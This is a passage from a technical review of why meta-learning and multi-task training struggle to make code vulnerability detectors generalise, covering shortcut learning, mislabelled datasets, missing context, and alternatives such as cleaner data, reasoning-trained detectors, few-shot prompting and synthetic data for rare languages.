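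Choosing the settings for such a method is also difficult. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM, an earlier method with the same aim, and averaged its accuracy over the three Colored MNIST domains. When they chose settings using labels from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they used only validation data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, because models that rely on the shortcut also do well on that validation data.

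Adding a domain that breaks the shortcut is simpler. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports experiments with a fourth Colored MNIST domain. Accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the median when the added domain reversed the usual correlation between colour and label.

### The semantic trap

In vulnerability detection, a shortcut can come from the choice of safe examples. In one such failure, which Huang and colleagues call the semantic trap, the model detects the kind of code that tends to have flaws instead of the flaw itself. They fine-tuned five language models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on C and C++ functions from three merged datasets. They trained each model on the same vulnerable functions twice, once with patched versions of those functions as the safe examples and once with unrelated safe functions.

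The table gives the range across the five models when trained to output only a verdict. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, is the average of accuracy on vulnerable code and accuracy on safe code, so guessing gets 50%.

| Safe code in training | Safe code in the test | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 22–30% | 75–81% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 94–95% | 51–52% |
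| Patched | Patched | 46–68% | 53–56% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 63–83% | 48–51% |

Models trained to distinguish vulnerable code from unrelated code did well at first, but did poorly when they had to recognise a repair. Merging three datasets with many projects didn't prevent this, because all three used the same easy contrast.

Patched examples remove that contrast, since both versions of a function do the same job. Training on them improved balanced accuracy on patched code by only about two to four points, and accuracy on unrelated code stayed at chance level. Wrong labels or missing evidence could explain why the models learned so little without the shortcut.

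Huang and colleagues also altered the test code in seven ways that don't affect what it does, such as renaming parameters and adding comments or unreachable code. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points, but for models trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict, it mostly fell by 1.1 points or less.

Training with reasoning cut false alarms, but mostly because the model flagged less code overall. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B trained against unrelated code flagged 65% of patched functions instead of 94%, but its recall also fell from 97% to 69%. Its balanced accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.4%, so it was barely better at telling flawed functions from patched ones.

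### Too few kinds of task

A training set with a million functions in two languages contains only one example of how a pair of languages can differ. A feature that works in both may work in a third, or its success in both may be a coincidence. Some gaps are certain. For example, a detector will not learn about use-after-free errors from Python projects, no matter how many it is trained on.

Pooling can also hide a failure on many domains. In an example from *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), one rule is wrong 30% of the time in every domain. Another is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Pooled training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is no better than guessing in half the domains.

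*The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) used task samplers, which control how varied the training tasks are, to test the usual view that more varied tasks produce a better meta-learned model. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) took a similar approach and found that low-diversity samplers often worked better for MAML and Reptile. High-diversity samplers worked better for prototypical networks and on some datasets, including Omniglot.

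These results are evidence against the idea that more variety is always better. But the samplers choose training tasks from the same benchmark as the test tasks. A team that has data for two languages and wants to support a third has a different problem, because no sampler can supply a kind of variation that is missing from the data. Success on the third language depends on whether the training tasks differ from each other in the way the target will differ from them.

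Miranda and colleagues used a "diversity coefficient" to measure the variety within whole benchmarks. The coefficient was low for two image benchmarks, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, which may explain why MAML did no better than ordinary training on either.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Unlike MAML, MLDG takes a gradient step on some training domains and measures the loss on others, so it favors updates that also help on other domains. This should make it better suited than MAML to a new domain without labels.

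Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared MLDG and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled domains, the simplest form of multi-task training. They used seven image datasets with three to six domains each and always tested on a domain left out of training. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

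With settings chosen on the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, MLDG 66.8% and the best method 67.2%. None of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their baseline did well because of a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They don't rule out that the same techniques could improve other methods.

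Later studies have mostly found the same result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several, including one in which better-tuned ordinary training beat all recent specialised methods on the same image datasets.

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), switching to a newer network helped as much as the best specialised training method. On four image datasets, ordinary training averaged 59.8% with an older network and 61.9% with a newer one, while specialised methods using the older network scored between 51.1% and 61.9%. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites a motion-sensor benchmark on which performance also varied substantially with the network and the test setting. A code model's robustness may likewise depend more on its pre-trained base than on the training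 method.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) separated test images by how well they matched what the network had learned in pre-training. On poorly matched images, specialised methods still beat ordinary training by up to 10%, although they all did badly. The closest equivalent in code may be private code in a rare language, so that would be a better place to look for an advantage than popular GitHub projects.

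*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that pooled training is worse than a method that uses information about the domain when the same input should get different labels in different domains. Vulnerability detection has this problem whenever projects differ in which checks they leave to the caller.

### Wrong labels

Most vulnerability datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But a fix that adds a size parameter to one function must also change every function that calls it. The dataset then labels the old versions of those callers as vulnerable, even though they had no flaw of their own.

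In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) had two security researchers review 300 functions labeled "vulnerable". The label was right for 39% of those from BigVul, 47% from Devign and 65% from DiverseVul. Changes made only to accommodate a fix caused between 38% and 66% of the errors. In Devign, about half the errors came from commits that had matched a keyword search but weren't security fixes.

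Such errors are especially damaging to few-shot adaptation. If 65% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, a support set with five of them has no errors only about 12% of the time. If 39% are right, the chance is below 1%. Multi-task training averages over thousands of functions, which would cancel out random errors, but mislabeling updated callers as vulnerable is a systematic error that can recur in every project.

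Wrong labels also encourage shortcuts. A safe function labelled as vulnerable contains no flaw to learn from, so the model can fit that label only by memorising something incidental, such as a name. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect on images with added label errors and misleading cues. Models that do better on familiar data normally do better on unfamiliar data too, but this relationship reversed among networks that had memorised the wrong labels, and a larger training set could lower accuracy on unfamiliar data.

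Stopping training before the network had memorised the errors largely prevented the reversal. Early stopping is an easy precaution for both methods, but the team flipped labels at random, and it may help less against systematic errors.

### Cleaner training data

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, cite earlier estimates that 20% to 71% of the labels in vulnerability datasets are wrong. They built a cleaner test set, BenchVul, and a cleaner training set, TitanVul, from the same seven public collections.

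BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each of 25 dangerous CWE types. Where real examples were scarce, language models wrote more. Seven researchers checked 275 of the pairs and judged 92% correct. For TitanVul, the team started with 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and removed duplicates. One language model then assessed each fix, another criticised the assessment and a third gave a final score. This left 38,863 pairs, none of which duplicate those in BenchVul.

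The table gives UniXcoder's accuracy after training on each dataset. The second column is the share of valid labels according to earlier studies.

| Training data | Valid labels | Accuracy on its own test split | BenchVul | BenchVul, C/C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25.0% | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36.0% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
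| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86.0% | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| CleanVul | 90.6% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| TitanVul | – | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

Training on BigVul gave the best score on its own test split and the worst on BenchVul. Training on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed, gave only 64.7% on BenchVul, while training on SafeCoder's 1,238 pairs gave 71.6%. This suggests that when training on many sources, a small clean source can be more useful than several large noisy ones.

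But label quality doesn't explain the whole pattern. BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul consist mainly of C and C++ code, while BenchVul covers more languages. On BenchVul's C and C++ functions alone, TitanVul's lead over PrimeVul shrinks from about 13 points to 2.4, a gap that could be due to chance because there are only 460 test functions. Models trained on the noisiest datasets still score worst on these functions, so label quality seems to matter.

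Cleaner data also didn't help every model. CodeBERT scored 58.3% on BenchVul after training on PrimeVul, but 50.4% after training on TitanVul, when it found only 2.4% of the vulnerable functions.

UniXcoder's accuracy was 18 points higher on BenchVul than on TitanVul's own test split, which suggests that BenchVul is an easier test. A likely reason is that the team chose BenchVul functions whose flaws a reader can understand without seeing other code. BenchVul's machine-written functions don't seem to make it easier. In the ICSE 2026 version of the study, which reports different scores, training on TitanVul gave 88.1% on BenchVul's real functions and 78.5% on its machine-written ones.

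Adding 100 generated vulnerable functions per CWE type to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul from 76.7% to 87.4%. The same generator produced part of BenchVul, which could inflate the gain, but accuracy on real functions also rose, from 88.1% to 93.2%, in the ICSE version. BenchVul doesn't hold out projects or CWE types, so these results show the value of cleaner and broader data but not robustness to a new domain.

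### Evidence outside the function

Sometimes the code given to the model doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. In an example from Risse and colleagues, a function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by an argument called `num_splits`. It crashes if that argument is zero, so it is vulnerable unless every caller ensures it isn't zero. If identical functions were vulnerable in 60% of projects and safe in the rest, no model given only the function could classify them with more than 60% accuracy.

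Risse and colleagues found 151 functions in their sample that were actually vulnerable, and confirming the flaw always required context from outside the function. That context was mostly in other functions (43–52%, depending on the dataset) or in the possible values of an argument (40–47%).

*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a lower estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each known defect, and judged that 99 (71.7%) needed evidence from outside the function. For 60% of those, the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls, and for 19% it was in a caller's checks.

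Differences between the datasets and the criteria could explain the gap between 100% and 72%. Risse and colleagues counted a function as needing context if a caller might already have ruled out the dangerous input, which is possible for almost any function that takes arguments. BenchVul's reviewers accepted most of its flaws as self-contained, so they presumably applied a looser standard. Missing evidence is common in ordinary datasets by any of these measures.

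Missing context also makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts, since a model that can't find the cause of a vulnerability can still reduce its loss with other cues. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it scored about as well as the best published detectors on the same datasets. Extra tasks such as VulLLM's don't supply the missing evidence. If an explanation in the training data depends on a caller that the model doesn't receive, the model can only learn to guess what the caller does.

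A few labels can reveal a project-wide convention, but giving the model the relevant code is the more general solution. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux driver that uses a pointer without checking whether it is null. Qwen3-4B consistently judged the driver function safe when it saw only that function, but a model can identify the flaw if it also sees the helper functions that may return null.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found, however, that simply adding surrounding code does not effectively solve the problem, probably because much of it is irrelevant. The system in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) instead reports the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, and a reviewer then checks whether the program allows them. A detector trained to report such conditions could be right about the TensorFlow function in every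 project, but someone would still have to check the function's callers.

### How to recognise each condition

| Condition | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Shared shortcut | A classifier given only function length or word counts scores about as well as the full model, or most false alarms appear when patched functions replace unrelated safe ones. |
| Too few or too similar tasks | Accuracy on the held-out domain changes sharply when one training domain is removed, or a support set from the wrong domain helps as much as one from the right domain. |
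| Wrong labels | Reviewers reject many labels in a random sample, or accuracy on a clean test set from new projects falls while training accuracy is still rising. |
| Missing evidence | Experts who see only the function can't decide whether it is vulnerable, but can once they see its callers and the functions it calls. |

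## Other ways to get the same robustness

Meta-learning needs labels from many projects, and extra training tasks need a location or an explanation for each flaw. A team could put the same effort into cleaner labels, written reasoning or a stronger general-purpose model. Hardly any studies compare these options with MAML or multi-task training on the same data, so the best available comparison is each method's gain over its own baseline and the effort it requires.

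### Aligning features with unlabelled code

Feature alignment makes use of a new project's code even when that code has no vulnerability labels. It trains a detector on labelled code from another project while pushing the detector's embeddings of the new code to resemble its embeddings of the labelled code. If this works, the boundary the detector learned between vulnerable and safe code also holds in the new project.

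Du, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Geometrical and Statistical Domain Adaptation for Cross-domain Code Vulnerability Detection*, built a method called MNCRI, which adds two losses to ordinary training:

1. For each function, MNCRI finds the most similar functions in the other project. If two functions are on each other's lists, a contrastive loss pulls their embeddings together. It does the same for functions in the old project that share a label, and pushes other functions apart.
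2. A second loss reduces the overall difference between the projects, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

With s for functions from the old project, t for functions from the new one and k for a similarity measure, MMD is

MMD = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 mean k(s, t)

It is small when functions are about as similar across projects as within them. MNCRI multiplies each new function's share of the last term by 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability that the function is vulnerable. A function with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0. Code unlike anything in the old project should therefore have less influence.

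The table compares plain CodeT5 with CodeT5 trained with MNCRI. The precision figures follow from the published recall and F1.

| Old project → new project | CodeT5, F1 | MNCRI, F1 | MNCRI, recall | MNCRI, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg → QEMU | 49.5 | 58.2 | 85.9% | 44% |
| QEMU → FFmpeg | 39.4 | 55.4 | 56.7% | 54% |
| ReVeal → FFmpeg | 35.7 | 50.2 | 46.6% | 54% |
| ReVeal → QEMU | 20.4 | 31.5 | 24.4% | 44% |
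| QEMU → ReVeal | 15.0 | 25.7 | 57.1% | 17% |
| FFmpeg → ReVeal | 12.1 | 17.5 | 18.7% | 16% |

The average gain of 11 points is large, but the best score is no higher than a detector that flags every function might get. *Data and Context Matter*, by Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, reports that about 42% of the functions in the combined FFmpeg and QEMU dataset are vulnerable. If QEMU's share is similar, flagging everything there would give an F1 of about 59. In transfer from FFmpeg to QEMU, MNCRI raised recall from 59% to 86% but precision only from 43% to 44%, so it mostly flagged more code.

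The result for transfer from QEMU to ReVeal is better evidence. Only about 10% of ReVeal's functions are vulnerable, and the detector found 57% of the vulnerable ones with a false-alarm rate of roughly 32%.

Alignment has an inherent problem when flaws are more common in one project than in the other. Suppose a detector correctly flags the 42% of functions that are vulnerable in the old project. If alignment made the two sets of embeddings identical, the detector would also flag 42% of the functions in the new project. With only 10% of those functions vulnerable, at least 32% of the project's functions would be false alarms. MNCRI's weighting is meant to limit excessive alignment, but removing it lowered F1 by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

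MNCRI needs no labels from the new project for training, but it needs a separate training run for each project. Users also have to choose the number of neighbours, and the paper compares the options by F1 on QEMU, which requires labels. Adding labels for 20% of the target samples raised F1 on QEMU only from 58.2 to 59.9. The paper doesn't include a baseline fine-tuned on the same labels without alignment, which would show whether alignment still helps once those labels are available.

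### Cleaner data and longer inputs

Safdar and colleagues focused on the training data. Their dataset, VulGate, combines and cleans ten earlier collections and adds newer flaws. It contains 236,663 C and C++ functions from 792 projects, and about half of the functions are vulnerable. It also includes many hard negatives, which are safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones, often because a fix changed a single line. Collecting and processing the data took about three months, plus a total of 100 hours for three security experts to check parts of it.

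The team trained CodeBERT and a version of UniXcoder and tested them on three sets kept out of training:

| Test set | Vulnerable / safe functions | CodeBERT, F1 | UniXcoder, F1 | UniXcoder, precision | UniXcoder, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Linux flaws | 78 / 1,805 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 93.7% | 64.1% |
| PrimeVul | 7,422 / 7,164 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| Code written by Claude | 150 / 150 | 17.3 | 64.8 | 92.0% | 50.0% |

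Safdar and colleagues call these results a breakthrough in generalisation, mainly because an earlier UniXcoder detector had an F1 of only about 21 on PrimeVul. But that detector was tested on PrimeVul's real mix of about 33 safe functions for every vulnerable one, while the new test is balanced. UniXcoder's precision and recall on the balanced test imply a false-alarm rate of about 14%. At 33 to 1, the same error rates would give a precision of about 17% and an F1 of about 28, an improvement of about 7 points instead of 68.

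PrimeVul is also a weak test of transfer, because VulGate was built partly from it. The team removed overlapping functions, but the remaining ones come from the same source. UniXcoder scored 88.9 on VulGate's test split and 89.1 on PrimeVul, so PrimeVul doesn't seem to have been an unfamiliar domain. The size of the test set is also puzzling, since the paper lists only 6,968 vulnerable functions in all of PrimeVul.

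The Linux result is much more impressive, with about 50 of 78 flaws found and only three or four false alarms. It is also far better than the single-digit F1 scores that other researchers measured for trained detectors on recent Linux flaws. The paper doesn't say whether VulGate's training data contains other Linux code, which could explain part of the difference.

The evidence for longer inputs comes from BigVul alone. Doubling the input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised the F1 of two UniXcoder versions from 84.7 to 94.2 and from 88.8 to 94.7. A longer limit keeps flaws near the end of a long function in the input, but it also lets the model distinguish a 600-token function from a 1,000-token one, which makes length more useful as a shortcut. BigVul has many wrong labels, and the test code came from the same sources as the training code, so the gain may not carry over to new projects.

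VulGate's experiments don't separate the effects of cleaning, hard negatives and the choice of model. The earlier comparison of UniXcoder trained on TitanVul with UniXcoder trained on noisier datasets is better evidence that clean labels help.

### Training a model to reason

Unlike VulLLM and MSIVD, the detector that Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained reasons before it gives a verdict. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and used two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as teachers:

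1. Each teacher analyses every training function eight times. The team keeps the shortest reasoning that ends in the right answer.
2. If every attempt fails, the teachers try again with human-written advice for that vulnerability type. This yields about 30% more usable data.
3. The small model trains on the full reasoning, then on shortened versions of it.

The training set has about 13,000 Python, C and C++ functions and multi-function samples. Six vulnerability types in the Python test and 14 in the C and C++ test were absent from training, as was Java. The table gives F1:

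| Training | Python, all types | Python, held-out types | C, all types | C, held-out types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Answers only, no reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Unfiltered reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

Training on reasoning lowered overall scores by 5 to 7 points but raised scores on held-out types by 9 points in C and 22 in Python. This would be expected if the model trained only on answers relied more on shortcuts. But the model trained on unfiltered reasoning, including reasoning that led to wrong answers, did much worse on held-out C types than the answers-only model.

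The Python figures are uncertain because that test has only 142 functions across 24 types, so the six held-out types probably cover a few dozen functions. The scoring may also favour reasoning, because the detectors have to name the right CWE type. A model trained only to output answers may be less likely to name a type missing from its training answers, even when it detects the flaw.

The Java test is easier than it sounds because all 5,809 samples come from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, and VulnLLM-R had trained on Juliet's C and C++ programs. The model may have recognised the patterns of Juliet's flaws rather than learned to find flaws in real Java projects.

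Java was also missing only from the fine-tuning data, and the base model had almost certainly been trained on plenty of it. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) found that a larger, code-specialised model from the same family solved 83% of a standard set of Java problems without further training. Nie and colleagues argue that the transfer can't come from the base model's existing knowledge, because that model detects vulnerabilities poorly. But a model can be good at Java and still need training to find vulnerabilities in it. The base model had probably also been trained on public descriptions of the held-out CWE types, and the teachers' reasoning may mention some of those types while ruling them out.

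VulnLLM-R is good evidence that reasoning helps a model use what it learned in pre-training, but not that the model can handle a language or flaw it was never trained on. Training took at least 200,000 teacher responses, 16 per function. The finished model writes about 360 tokens per answer, so running it still takes little compute.

### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting is sometimes described as meta-learning without weight updates. Pre-training corresponds to MAML's outer loop, and reading the examples in the prompt replaces the inner gradient steps. Unlike MAML, pre-training doesn't usually include small vulnerability-detection tasks with their own support and query sets.

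Which examples a prompt includes can matter more than whether it includes any. In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-5-mini 20 labelled functions per prompt, chosen at random, from the model's past mistakes, or by similarity to the function under test. The table gives the models' accuracy on balanced test sets.

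| Test set | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, random | Qwen, past mistakes | Qwen, most similar | GPT-5-mini, no examples | GPT-5-mini, most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, Python | 70.5% | 61.6% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| DiverseVul, C/C++ | 49.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| SVEN, C/C++ | 50.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| PrimeVul, C/C++ | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 55.5% |

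Similar examples clearly helped both models on Python, but random ones made Qwen worse. On two of the three C and C++ sets, no choice of examples got Qwen meaningfully above chance. When the prompt included its past mistakes, Qwen flagged every function in all four sets as vulnerable, which gives an F1 of 66.7. On PrimeVul, neither this prompt nor the one with similar examples made Qwen better than guessing, even though the second had a much lower F1 of 10.4.

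Searching for similar examples also requires a large labelled pool, so a prompt with 20 examples may depend on hundreds or thousands of labels. Hannan and colleagues drew their examples from the same datasets as the test functions. A new project has no such pool, and examples from other projects will usually be less similar.

If a team does have the pool, fine-tuning a small model on it may work better. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Trad and Chehab (2025) gave models functions known to be vulnerable and asked which of four CWE types applied. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, scored an F1 of 36.4 without examples and 74.1 with 20 similar ones. CodeBERT scored 91.2 after 40 minutes of fine-tuning on one modest GPU.

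Much of the benefit of retrieval may come from near copies. Copying the labels of the most similar function gave exactly the right set of types 41.8% of the time, compared with 52.6% for Gemini with 20 examples. Trad and Chehab didn't hold out any domain, so CodeBERT's lead could shrink on unfamiliar code. They list the cost of prompting as zero, but that covers only training. The model must also process 20 extra functions for each one it classifies.

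### General-purpose models on real projects

Most experiments with MAML and multi-task training on code used models with between 100 million and 13 billion parameters and gave them one function at a time. General-purpose models are now much larger, and they can look up other parts of a project when a function doesn't contain enough evidence.

Nie and colleagues tested this approach on modified versions of five real projects, including the web server Nginx, with 25 known flaws among about 8,800 functions. For each function, the model received code from up to three call paths leading to it and could request other functions by name. They ran the same setup with VulnLLM-R and two commercial models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

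All three found far more of the flaws than the conventional tools. CodeQL, a widely used program analyser, found two. But the commercial models also raised many false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program with two known flaws in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the three but missed more flaws in Nginx. VulnLLM-R also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in actively maintained software.

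Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 date from early 2025 and much stronger models have replaced them, so this comparison doesn't show that a small specialised model beats a current general-purpose one. Part of VulnLLM-R's skill also comes from o3, because the project-level version was trained on records of o3's tool use.

Newer models did poorly in Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, but those tests gave them only isolated functions. The models would probably do better with access to the whole project.

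A better base model can also help as much as a new training method. When Nie and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen2.5-7B, F1 rose by 6.8 points on Python and 4.8 on C and C++, but fell by 1.2 on Java. Gains of a few points from MAML or an extra task on CodeBERT may disappear when the base model changes. Before training a detector, a team should therefore test a current general-purpose model with access to the project. The test should use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended and count false alarms as well as hits.

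### Where small models still have a use

Cost is the clearest reason to use a small model. VulnLLM-R checked each of the five projects in under an hour on a single data-centre GPU, which makes frequent scans affordable. A small detector can also screen code for a larger model. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, a detector with 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate would pass on about 31% of them all. This would cut the larger model's work by more than two thirds, but a tenth of the vulnerable functions would never reach that model. MulVuln raises too many false alarms to reduce the larger model's work by much.

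Another reason to use an in-house model, as Nie and colleagues point out, is that it avoids sending private code to another company. A large open-weight model run on the company's own servers also keeps the code private, but needs more hardware.

Some companies also have their own programming languages, which barely appear in the training data of general-purpose models. Giagnorio and colleagues studied this case using Gleam and MoonBit, two recent public languages with very little code online. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved 59% to 89% of hard programming tasks in Python and Java but at most about 1% in the new languages. Most failures were syntax errors.

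Adding examples to the prompt helped somewhat. Five similar examples raised GPT-4o's success rate on an easier set of Gleam tasks from 7.6% to 15.5%. Continued pre-training of open models on 28 million tokens of Gleam or 14 million of MoonBit worked best, raising success on the hard tasks to about 15%.

Continued pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the team trained the base version and then added the difference between the original instruction-following and base weights:

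new weights = base weights after further training + (instruction weights − base weights)

This raised success on the hard tasks above 25%, without the cost of a full round of instruction training.

Synthetic data is an option when even that much code is unavailable. Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, used larger models to write solutions in Julia and in Ballerina, a rare language for network services. Their method returns compiler errors and failed tests to the model that wrote the code, and keeps only solutions that pass every test. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on fewer than 1,000 solutions per language, then used reinforcement learning on about 500 problems, with higher rewards for programs that pass more tests. The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt:

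| Training | Julia, easier tasks | Julia, harder tasks | Ballerina, easier tasks | Ballerina, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Synthetic solutions | 57.9% | 18.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% |
| With reinforcement learning too | 68.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |

The total cost was $54.02. The paper's error analysis gives 63.5% instead of 68.6% for the final Julia model, but the gain is large either way. The choice of problems mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning on problems of random difficulty lowered the Julia model's score to 52.2%. If every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, the method has no better attempt to reinforce.

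Tests can also improve results without any training. Samaraweera and colleagues describe CodeT, which generates several programs along with tests and picks a program based on how well the programs and tests agree. CodeChemist adapts the general approach of using more computation per answer so that it works for programming languages with little data. Both methods need extra computation for every request, while synthetic training data needs it only once.

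For code generation in a rare language, these methods look more practical than meta-training on Python and Java, as CDCS did for code search, although nobody has compared them directly. They depend on compilers and tests to check the training data automatically. Vulnerability detection has no equally easy check, because a function can pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw. A company could use these methods to teach a model to write its private language, but it would still need known flaws or expert labels to train a vulnerability detector for that language.
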